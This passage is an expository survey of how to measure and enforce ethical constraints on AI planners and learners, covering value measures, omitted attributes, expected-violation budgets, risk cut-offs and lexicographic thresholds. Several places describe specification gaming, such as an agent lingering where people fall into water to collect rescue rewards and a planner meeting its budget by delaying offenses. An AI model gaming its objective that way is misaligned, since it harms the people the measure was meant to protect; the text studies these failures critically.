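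The method's main check on its scores is coherence, the share of comparisons that the scores order correctly, averaged over people. This check also uses only order. But the method then combines the values in a weighted sum, which needs equal steps. Suppose two values have equal weight, and one train route scores 1 and 3 while another scores 2.2 and 2. The second route wins by 4.2 to 4. Squaring every score keeps the order on each value, so coherence stays the same, but the first route now wins by 10 to 8.84. Separate thresholds would avoid this problem because they use only order.

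People in the model share one set of scores but belong to groups that weight the values differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on real data about choices between train routes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to whole courses of action, each scored by adding up the scores of its steps. Both versions assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they weight it. The 2026 paper gives medicine as an example of a field where this holds.

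It doesn't hold for fairness in American hiring. Suppose half the people asked call a screen fair if it ignores race, and the other half call it fair if it selects similar shares of each group. On the pairs where the two halves give opposite answers, no single fairness score can agree with more than half the answers. Low coherence would at least show the designers that people were using "fair" to mean two different things.

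The third way is to define a formula. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, start from how well a single decision i meets an ethical standard, which they write as a_i. With N decisions, they get four scores:

- The individual score is a_i itself.
- The total score is the sum of a_i over all decisions.
- The ratio score is the share of decisions that meet the standard, where each a_i is either 0 or 1.
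- The average score is the sum divided by N, where a_i can also take values in between.

If a hiring system makes 1,000 decisions and adequately explains 900, its ratio score for transparency is 0.9. The ratio needs only a yes or no for each decision, and it has a true zero and a fixed unit. An average of graded scores requires equal steps between the grades of transparency. It can also hide how failures are distributed, since an average of 0.9 could mean that every explanation was slightly incomplete or that one applicant in ten got none. A total count of violations grows with use. A system that violates a standard in 1% of a million decisions has 10,000 violations, while one that violates it in 5% of a thousand has 50, so the first system is worse by total but better by ratio.

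All the scores except the individual one depend on what counts as a decision. If the hiring system also applies five unexplained filters to each application, and each filter counts as a decision, it has explained 900 decisions out of 6,000 and its score falls to 0.15. Waters and colleagues accept that there may be no single right way to count decisions, and warn that comparisons between systems are unlikely to mean much unless their decisions are counted the same way. Their formula also lets an evaluator count a more important decision as more than one unit, which brings back the problem of assigning numbers by hand.

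### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and the 1978 Guidelines apply it to hiring. Under them, an employer can defend a test by showing that it measures a characteristic important for the job, such as conscientiousness. The employer can also defend a test by showing that its scores correlate with job performance (criterion-related validity), or that it is a sample of the work itself, like a typing test for a typist (content validity).

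The 2026 dispute is partly about how much evidence to demand. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 25 "essential" items of documentation for construct validity alone, considers this far too burdensome, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the old legal question of whether a screen measures what the job requires applies equally to a machine that scores résumés. Designers who presume that a measure is valid will not find out when it isn't, regardless of what an employer has to prove in court.

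A measure can miss part of the value it is meant to capture. If designers measure privacy by minutes of identifiable video, a sensor on the bathroom door gets a perfect score because it records no video, even though it logs every visit. A resident might mind this more than a camera in the hall. To check the measure, the designers could compare it with other signs of privacy, such as which devices residents unplug. If the two disagree, at least one of them is measuring something other than privacy.

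Some measures have flaws that appear only when someone tries to score well on them. Dargasz's weighted agent earned a reward for each rescue, so it waited where people fell in. The reward was meant only to ensure that nobody was left in the water. Scoring the agent on the share of people in the water whom it rescued would have given it no credit for finding more emergencies.

The first employer in the hiring table can also improve its ratio without treating anyone more fairly. Suppose it words its advertisement so that 40 women whom it would have rejected never apply. It hires the same people, but it now selects 21 of 60 women, or 35%, compared with 30% of men. The men's rate is 0.86 of the women's, which also passes. The Guidelines make an exception for employers who discourage applicants. The employer could also pass by selecting three more women because they are women, which is itself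 discrimination under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's central complaint is that measuring disparities pushes employers toward such choices. It cites New Haven, where the city threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that doing so had broken the law.

### Values that nobody measured

A set of measures can also fail by leaving out a value, even if each measure is valid. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved how much harm this omission can do when a machine maximizes its score. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine's score is based on only some of these attributes.

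Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the gains could outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which they don't. Write U(s) for how good state s really is, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that s is possible. The first condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with

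C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, maximizing the incomplete score eventually brings U below u, however low u is, whichever attributes the designers included and however the machine goes about it. The first condition holds, for instance, if each attribute adds less and less value relative to its cost as it grows, provided that values and costs add up across attributes and the cost of an extra unit never shrinks toward zero.

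Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only the first two, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The floor at zero limits the damage here, which is why the theorem requires an attribute that can fall a long way.

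The theorem doesn't apply directly to satisficing. If the system stops as soon as revenue and engagement reach 4, and takes the resources equally from diversity and well-being, the total is about 19.7. But an outcome with 4 each for revenue and engagement and 0 each for diversity and well-being also meets the thresholds, and its total is 8. A tie-break can bring back the original problem. For example, if the system maximizes revenue once engagement reaches 4, revenue ends at 9.2 and diversity and well-being end at 0, for a total of 13.2.

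One remedy in the paper is to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In this example, that would leave no room for improvement, and the total would stay at 16. With a lower floor of 4 each for diversity and well-being, a system that maximizes the other two attributes raises the total to 19.7. The designers would then need some measure of well-being, but a crude one might be enough to hold a floor. The paper's other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, before the machine has moved far. This can guarantee improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and each new objective covers the attributes that matter most at that point.

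### Checks before setting a level

Designers can find many of these problems before they choose any number:

- **Look for counterexamples at each step.** Ask the people affected for a case that meets the requirement but violates the norm, like the sensor on the bathroom door, and for a case that does the reverse.
- **Fix what counts.** Write down who is an applicant, what is a decision and when a night begins, and use the same definitions for every option.
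- **Match the scale to the rule.** If the rule adds or subtracts scores, someone has to justify equal steps, and a learned score needs a familiar option to anchor it.
- **Estimate the error.** For the first employer in the hiring table, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.45 to 1.08, so its data can't distinguish a serious gap from no gap. It needs more applicants, or several years' figures, before the difference between 0.75 and 0.8 is worth arguing about.
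- **Try to cheat.** Train a system in simulation to maximize the measure and nothing else, then watch what it does.
- **List what is missing.** Record even rough figures for the values without thresholds, such as false alarms or how often the man turns the system off, so that someone can notice if they get worse.

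## Limiting expected violations over a whole course of action

Designers who can measure each value still need a rule for applying the thresholds. A machine that acts many times can stay within a limit at every step and still do a lot of harm in total, so one option is to limit the total. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), describe a planner that does this and try it on a simulated self-driving car.

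They could have lowered the car's reward whenever it drove dangerously, and they give two reasons for not doing so. A small change to a reward can change a machine's behavior a great deal, and a single reward for both task and ethics forces designers to convert between things that may share no scale. Their planner keeps the two apart. The task is a Markov decision process with rewards for arriving quickly, and the ethics is a test that a whole policy either passes or fails. The planner looks for the policy π that will

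maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected total reward and ρ(π) means that π passes the test. No saving of time can make up for failing. Among the policies that pass, though, only time counts, so the planner will use up whatever the test allows if that gets the car there sooner.

### Duties, penalties and a tolerance

One version of the test borrows from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, and that these can conflict. The designers supply three things:

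- a set of duties, Δ;
- a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s;
- a tolerance τ, the largest expected total of penalties that a policy may incur.

Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and Δ(s′) for the duties that the machine neglects in s′. The expected total penalty from state s onward is

J(s) = Σ over s′ of T(s, π(s), s′) × [ Σ over δ in Δ(s′) of φ(δ, s′) + J(s′) ].

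This is the penalty in the next state plus everything expected after it, averaged over the possible next states. If d(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the policy passes when

Σ over s of d(s) J(s) ≤ τ.

The car has two duties, "smooth operation" and "careful operation". It neglects the first when it drives slowly with few pedestrians around, and the second when it drives at high speed, or at normal speed with many pedestrians around. Neglecting careful operation carries the higher penalty. The designers don't have to weigh ethics against time, but because both penalties go into one total, they still have to decide how many slow drives down an empty road are as bad as one fast drive past a crowd.

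### Turning the test into a linear program

Checking every policy in turn is hopeless, because even ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 of them. The planner instead solves for μ(s, a), the expected number of times the machine takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of taking a in s, c(s, a) for the expected penalty, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the count at each step. The problem becomes

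maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ over a of μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every s′,

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, and

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ τ.

The long equation requires the visits to each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Only the last line, which limits expected violations, sets an ethical constraint. No line multiplies one unknown by another, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. In the resulting policy, the machine in state s takes action a with probability μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, ·).

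A limit on expected violations may require the machine to act at random. Suppose a car has one road to drive, and speeding on it saves 40 seconds but incurs a penalty of 10. If the tolerance is an expected penalty of 3, the car can't always speed, but never speeding wastes time. The best policy is to speed with probability 0.3, which saves 12 seconds on average and has an expected penalty of exactly 3.

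The linear program discounts future penalties, although the formula for J does not, so a late offense counts for less than an early one. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 10 incurred after 20 steps counts as about 1.2. A machine could therefore meet its limit partly by delaying its offenses.

Svegliato and colleagues also give two versions without a tolerance. In the one based on divine command theory, designers list forbidden states, and a policy is allowed only if it has no chance of entering one. In the one based on virtue ethics, designers record how moral exemplars acted, and the machine may do only what an exemplar did in the same state. Neither version needs penalties, but both can easily rule out every policy, since the machine may be unable to avoid all risk of entering a forbidden state or may face a state that no exemplar faced. When the planner returns no policy, Svegliato and colleagues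 advise developers to reconsider the system, and to change the model or the ethical settings only if that seems safe.

### The simulated city

The test city has streets, county roads and highways with limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. The car can drive at the limit or ten miles per hour above or below it, and each road has a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. Svegliato and colleagues calculated the price of morality for three trips. This is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the test and that of the best policy that passes it. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein explain in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* that they take the largest gap because an average could hide a state where the test greatly reduces the value. The table gives the price as a percentage of the value of the best policy without the test.

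| Test | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
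| Exemplars | Also avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

A car with a tolerance of zero should drive just like the car with the longer list of forbidden states, so its price on the first trip would be 21.13%. The first three units of tolerance then lower the price by about 5.1 percentage points, the next three by 4.1 and the last three by slightly less. The gain from one more small unit is called the shadow price of the tolerance. These figures don't show whether 9 is a lenient tolerance, because Svegliato and colleagues describe the penalties only as low and high, and multiplying the tolerance and every penalty by ten would not change how the car drives.

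The last row doesn't fit the definition of the exemplar test. Adding exemplars gives the car more behavior to copy, so the price should fall or stay the same, but it rises on every trip. The car must have had to satisfy both sets of exemplars at once.

On the trip that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car with a tolerance of 9 uses all of it on the first road. There it sometimes speeds when there are few pedestrians, and drives at normal speed instead of slowing down when there are many. It drives carefully on every later road. The tolerance limits the total penalty but not how it is distributed across roads, so the people on the first road bear all the extra risk.

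### Seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues then asked seven experts in planning and robotics, none with a background in ethics, to program the car. The car was allowed to speed in light traffic or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average. It was never allowed to speed in heavy traffic. Each expert enforced these requirements once by changing the rewards and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order.

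With duties and a tolerance, every expert produced the fastest policy that met the requirements, which had exactly one violation on average. With rewards, most of the policies broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The tolerance method also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45.

The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the method because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance. Rewards can hardly express such a requirement. In the one-road example, a fixed deduction for speeding makes the car speed always or never, except at the single deduction where speeding and not speeding score the same. The experts were also given their requirements, so the study shows that the method makes a tolerance easier to program but did not test whether people can choose a good one. Svegliato and colleagues warn that the method does not replace working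 out which requirements a system should have.

### What an average hides

Suppose one policy incurs a penalty of 3 on every run, while another has a 1% chance of a penalty of 300 on each run and otherwise incurs none. Both have an expected penalty of 3 per run, so both pass at a tolerance of 3. Designers may not care which policy they get if the penalties represent scratched paint, but they will if a penalty of 300 represents a pedestrian's death. Over 100 independent runs, the second policy has a 63% chance of causing at least one such death.

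The simplest remedy is to raise the penalty for a death. At 3,000 instead of 300, the second policy averages 30 and fails. But this doesn't help when the harm comes from many small offenses in the same run, because μ(s, a) measures only how often something happens on average, not whether the occurrences fall in the same run. To limit each run, designers can add the running total of penalties to the state and forbid states where it is too high. The car's policy can then depend on how much of the allowance has been used. The program gets larger, since it needs a separate copy of every road for each possible total. If chance alone can push the total over the limit, no policy will pass. Designers may then prefer to limit the probability of going over, as in the monitoring example.

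### Two skiers

Limits on probability look most natural for acts that are wrong no matter what good they do. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how a prohibition on such acts could apply when it is uncertain whether an act is wrong. If any chance of doing wrong rules out an act, almost everything is forbidden, since almost any act might break some forgotten promise, but if only certainty rules it out, the prohibition never applies. That leaves a cut-off in between, like the one Dargasz set for her package-carrying agent.

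Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) illustrates the problem with two skiers heading down a mountain by different paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. Suppose it is right to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, and absolutely wrong to shoot one who is doing it unknowingly. The marksman thinks each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and accepts a risk of up to 5%.

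Shooting either skier alone passes, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, so shooting both fails. The marksman may therefore shoot each skier but may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately seems to remove this contradiction, but only if the marksman needs two bullets. Hitting both skiers with one bullet would be a single act with a 5.9% risk, so it would still fail, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

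Risk accumulates quickly for machines. If a robot takes 100 actions, each with an independent 3% risk of doing wrong, every action passes a 5% limit, but the robot has a 95% chance of doing wrong at least once.

### Replies to the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who apply the limit to each possible victim instead of each act. Neither skier faces more than a 3% risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, whether he uses one bullet or two. The contradiction returns if two acts endanger the same person. In a worse case from Huemer, a soldier with a 10% limit can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a million innocent people inside. Each inhabitant of the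 ten cities faces a risk of only 10%, so the limit allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), Tarsney keeps the limit on individual acts and tries to explain where the number comes from, since 5% seems no less arbitrary than 4% or 6%. Suppose someone wants to go to a ball game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any boredom. If the chance that the promise exists is 50% or more, then for any level of goodness, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out at least that good, and for some levels it is more likely. Choosing the game therefore seems hard to justify. At 49% the argument fails, because the game has a 51% chance of being a harmless pleasure and painting has only a 49% chance of turning out at least that well.

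In the simplest cases, then, the cut-off is one half. That is far too lenient, since it would let a judge convict a defendant who she thinks has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the cut-off as a minimum to which other principles may add, but admits that the difference between grave and trivial wrongs is still a problem. In the skier case, he holds that only single choices have a moral status of their own, and that one bullet can carry out two choices. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he makes just one choice, and its combined risk is too high. Tarsney concedes that this result is extremely counterintuitive.

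Others give up the cut-off. Huemer would give even very serious wrongs a finite weight and multiply it by the probability, so that two 3% risks count twice as much as one. A believer in absolute prohibitions can get close to this by capping the value of good results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many lives there are, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Killing someone who is certainly innocent is then never right, but taking a nearly 10% risk of killing an innocent person can be right if enough lives are at stake. Someone still has to choose the two values, but the 10% limit follows from them.

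### Does a budget for the whole policy escape?

Svegliato and colleagues' planner limits the expected penalty of a whole course of action, so it can't allow each of two shots but reject the pair. Suppose each wrongful killing has a penalty of 1, the tolerance is 0.05 and there is no discounting. Shooting both skiers has an expected penalty of 0.03 each, or 0.06 in total, which exceeds the tolerance. A planner that maximizes the expected number of people saved will shoot one skier for certain and the other with probability two-thirds, since 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If its only options are to shoot both with one bullet or shoot neither, it will shoot with probability five-sixths. Either way it saves about 16.7 of the 20 people on average, so the number of bullets no longer matters.

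Limiting the average leaves some people's survival to a random draw. With two bullets, ten people's lives depend on the draw. With one bullet, all twenty people's lives do, and one time in six they all die so that the average stays within the limit.

The limit also needs a defined start and end. If the planner starts afresh with its full tolerance before each shot, it will shoot both skiers, because each shot alone adds only 0.03 expected violations. A machine that replans after every action without counting the risks it has already taken is in effect limiting only single acts. If it does count them, what it may do now depends on what it has done before. Huemer raises this problem for juries. One jury might convict at 95% certainty, while another would need 99% because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. If juries must also count one another's risks, the standard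 rises with every trial. Car makers would face the same question about a fleet, because a thousand cars with a tolerance of 3 each have a combined tolerance of 3,000.

Huemer's main objection to limiting risk over a whole series of acts is that even tiny risks exceed the limit once there are enough acts. Suppose courts accept a 5% risk of ever punishing an innocent person, and convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. This is far too cautious by ordinary standards, but if each conviction carries nearly that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 5% after about 1,030 convictions. A fixed limit of 0.05 on the expected number of innocent people punished would be reached at about the same point.

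The courts could let the tolerance grow with the number of cases. At 0.05 per thousand convictions, they would accept about 50 wrongful convictions in a million. This seems a reasonable way to run a large system, and it makes the expected number of victims explicit. But it limits the average rate of wrongdoing, which would hardly satisfy someone who thinks that knowingly punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong.

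A limit on the rate also doesn't depend on who the 50 people are. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The people on the car's first street could reasonably question whether they are part of such a system.

### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson also devised hypothetical retrospection, a method that uses no cut-off. The decision-maker imagines each way things might turn out and asks whether the choice would look wrong in hindsight, given what anyone could have known beforehand. Suppose someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses and loses gets nothing but can still defend the decision because the chance was a good one, while a person who takes the apple has passed up that chance and has no such defense.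 The coin toss is therefore the better choice, and the decision-maker can conclude this without working out how many apples a holiday is worth.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into a program. They had considered cut-offs, but the exact value is open to debate, and tying it to an act's benefits would turn a theory of duties into an elaborate utilitarianism. For every possible outcome, their program constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a different action defeats this argument if the answer to two questions is yes:

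- Did this outcome violate a principle that the other one did not?
- Was this action more likely to violate that principle in the first place?

The program picks an action whose arguments all survive, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest probability of ending in an outcome whose argument survives.

Their test case is a university library system. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed, which would mean using their data. If it recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it, a 70% chance of passing with it and a 30% chance without it. The student's overall chance of passing is then 54%, compared with 30% if the system makes no recommendation. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out their data was used.

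If only the exam matters, the system recommends the book. It still does so if discovery is as bad as a pass is good, because the expected score is 0.49 for recommending and 0.30 for keeping quiet. If discovery is five times as bad, the score for recommending falls to 0.29 and the system keeps quiet. The choice therefore still depends on the weight given to discovery, and it changes when that weight passes 4.8. The system also keeps quiet if only the exam matters but a rule against misusing data is added. Recommending always breaks that rule, while keeping quiet remains defensible in the 30% of cases where the student passes anyway.

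The case of the two skiers is a harder test. Suppose the program applies two principles of equal rank, saving lives and not killing the innocent. Shooting nobody is indefensible in every outcome, because shooting both skiers would save more people. Shooting both is objectionable only if either skier is innocent. The program therefore shoots both, however many bullets that takes. But it would also shoot both if each had a 90% chance of being innocent, because shooting would still be defensible 1% of the time, and not shooting never would be. If not killing the innocent ranks first, the program shoots nobody, even when the risk of killing an innocent person is one in a billion. Cut-offs are meant to avoid both extremes.

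A follow-up paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to whole policies. It compares them by their "non-acceptability", the probability of ending in an outcome that is open to objection, summed over the moral theories under consideration. In its example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla, who is also diabetic. New supplies arrive in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance. Hal also has a 20% chance of being caught on the way to her house.

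| Moral theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait at home | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |

The ban on stealing adds 0.128 to the score. This equals the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and nobody catches him (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8), so the ban seems to count against the policy only in the few runs where he lives long enough to steal. In those runs, Carla has about an 85% chance of dying before the delivery, and 85% of 0.128 gives the 0.109 in the top row. Stealing gets a good score largely because it usually fails, so the plan would be less acceptable if Hal were healthier and more likely to reach the insulin.

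The 2025 planner differs from Svegliato and colleagues' in two more ways. It excludes random policies, partly because Kolker and colleagues doubt that randomness is acceptable in ethical decisions, so it would not hold a lottery over the skiers' victims. It also always returns a policy if one can reach the goal within its budget for time or money, whereas a planner with a tolerance may return none. This helps when the machine has to do something, as Hal does. But the least objectionable policy can still be terrible, and designers who want the machine to stop and call a person in such cases need to set a level of non-acceptability at which it does so.

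## Ranking values and satisfying them in order

A planner that has to pass every test may find no policy at all. Designers can make sure that a machine always has an answer, without treating all its values alike, by putting the values in order of priority. The thresholded lexicographic rule takes them one at a time, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only for words that share the first. Every value except the last has a threshold, and the rule has four steps:

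1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Take the most important value. If any actions reach its threshold, keep those and drop the others. If none does, keep only the action or actions that score highest on it.
3. Do the same for the next value, considering only the actions that are left.
4. At the last value, choose the action with the highest score.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to keeping the actions with the highest min(q_i(a), t_i), where q_i(a) is the score of action a on value i and t_i is the threshold for that value. Scores above the threshold count as equal to it.

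Suppose a system ranks privacy above usefulness and can take one of three actions.

| Action | Privacy | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 9 |

With a privacy threshold of 6, A and B pass, and the rule picks B because it is more useful. Any threshold above 4 and up to 7 gives the same result. Above 7 the rule picks A, and at 4 or below it picks C.

A threshold of 9.5 also leads to A, because no action reaches it and the rule then keeps the best one for privacy. Usefulness no longer matters unless two actions tie exactly. Suppose a fourth action, D, scores 8.9 on privacy and 9 on usefulness. At a threshold of 8.5 the rule picks D. At 9.5 it picks A, which gives up seven points of usefulness for a tenth of a point of privacy and still falls short of the threshold. Designers who set the first threshold slightly higher than any action can reach get a machine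 that maximizes one value and ignores all the others, including any thresholds on them. They may not notice, because the machine still returns an action.

### Measuring down from the best option

One way to avoid unreachable thresholds is to set a slack, which is how far an action may fall below the best one available. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a threshold, such as getting somewhere in 30 minutes, with a slack, such as getting there at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip.

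Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares a strict rule for choosing actions with one that allows slack. In one example, a self-driving taxi can stop on the road for a customer, for an expected reward of 100, or drive on to a parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 kilometers per hour, for expected rewards of 40, 60 and 80 respectively. Stopping on the road and driving at 70 each break a traffic rule. The strict rule first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, driving at 30 or 50, and then picks the one with the higher expected reward, driving at 50.

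In another example, three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict rule picks the first. With a slack of 0.3, the second also passes and is chosen for its higher reward. Alcaraz wants some slack because a learning program's estimates are never exact. A strict rule would discard an action estimated at 0.998 in favor of one at 0.999, even if the two were really equal.

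Slack makes the required level depend on which options are available. The best privacy score in the table is 9, so with a slack of 3, actions need at least 6 and the rule picks B. If A becomes unavailable, the best score is 7, actions need only 4, and the rule picks C. The rule did not pick A when it was available, yet removing it changes the choice between B and C. This violates one of Arrow's conditions.

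Alcaraz also suggests setting the slack as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. In his three-action example, a 10% slack allows 0.1 expected violations, so only the first action passes. Adding a fourth action with ten expected violations makes the rule more lenient, because 10% then allows one expected violation and the rule picks the third action. Fixed thresholds have neither problem, so they are better suited to things people are owed.

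### Why the rule is hard to learn

The rule takes a few lines of code for a single choice. It is much harder to apply to a sequence of choices, because the usual method is to work backwards, as the house seller did, and that works only if the best choice in a later state doesn't depend on what else might have happened.

Thresholds on expected totals violate this assumption. Suppose the privacy threshold is 5, and a coin toss decides whether the system can take only A or can choose between B and C. Planning to choose B gives an average privacy of 8 and an average usefulness of 4, while planning to choose C gives 6.5 and 5.5. Both plans meet the threshold, so before the toss the plan with C is better because it is more useful. But if the toss leads to the choice between B and C and the system applies the rule again, it picks B, because C's privacy score of 4 is below the threshold.

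Q-learning, one of the most common methods of reinforcement learning, relies on the same assumption. For each action in each state, the program estimates the total reward that will follow if it chooses as well as possible from then on, and it corrects the estimate after every step. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári combined this method with thresholds in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu show that the combination can fail even in a tiny maze.

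In their maze, the straight route to the goal takes two steps but crosses a penalty square, while a four-step detour avoids it. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding penalties second. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and this value shrinks by a tenth for each step after the first. At the start, the straight route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³, or 0.729. Any threshold above 0.729 for the goal rules out the detour, so the agent crosses the penalty square.

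A threshold of 0.729 or less allows the detour, but it also lets the agent keep bumping into the wall at the last square before the goal. Stepping into the goal from that square is worth 1. Bumping into the wall is worth 0.9, because the estimate is based on the agent stepping into the goal on its next move. Both actions meet the threshold and neither incurs a penalty, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal, at this step or any later one.

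Slack doesn't help, because it would have to be at least 0.171 (0.9 − 0.729) to allow the detour and less than 0.1 (1 − 0.9) to rule out the wall. Both conditions can be met only if rewards shrink by more than about 38% per step, and designers normally make them shrink much less.

A longer maze has four rows of penalty squares between start and goal. Squares in the first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, those in the middle two carry a penalty of 4, and each row takes two extra steps to avoid. Neither version of the rule can produce the natural policy of going around the high-penalty rows and crossing the low-penalty ones. The estimates rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow the first detour allows all the later ones. With slack the problem is reversed, because a two-step delay lowers the estimate more near the goal, and enough slack for the last detour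 is therefore enough for all the earlier ones.

Vamplew and colleagues had already found in 2011 that the method also fails when the first value accumulates along the way, as penalties do. It compares the threshold only with what the agent has yet to receive, leaving out what it has already received. A car that had used up its tolerance on the first road would start the second road as if it had used none.

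### Three repairs

Tercan and Prabhu's simplest remedy is to include the running total in the state. In their example, a driver has a fixed budget for tolls, which an employer reimburses, and wants to end up in the most enjoyable city. The state therefore includes the money left. At the end of the trip, the driver's reward is the pleasure of the destination if the trip stayed within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. This is an ordinary problem with a single reward, so standard methods are proven to find the best policy.

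The proof that this reward ranks trips correctly covers only completed trips, not trips whose outcome is still uncertain. Suppose the penalty is 20 for each dollar over budget. A trip worth 10 with a 5% chance of going a dollar over scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, which beats a trip worth 8 that is certain to stay within budget. The penalty then acts as an exchange rate between money and pleasure, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. If there are several thresholds, designers also have to find out how many of the most important ones the agent can meet together. They can add thresholds one at a time, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that it is hard to tell a set the agent cannot meet from one it is slow to learn to meet.

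The second remedy corrects the estimates. When the program estimates how well an action serves the first value, it assumes that the agent will next take whichever passing action scores best on the second value. The estimate for bumping into the wall is then no longer too high, but the estimates can start to cycle. Once bumping passes, the program predicts more bumping, so the estimate falls below the threshold and bumping no longer passes. The program then predicts that the agent will step into the goal, and the estimate rises again. A buffer can stop the agent's behavior from alternating, but the quality of that behavior depends on the initial estimates. The method also covers only two values.

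The third remedy adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. At each update, the program finds the most important value still below its threshold and computes the policy change that would improve it fastest. It then rotates the direction of this change until it is within 90° − Δ of the direction that would most improve each higher-ranked value. At Δ = 0, the update is guaranteed not to harm the higher-ranked values only if it is infinitely small, so a larger Δ adds a safety margin. If no direction meets all the conditions, the program stops.

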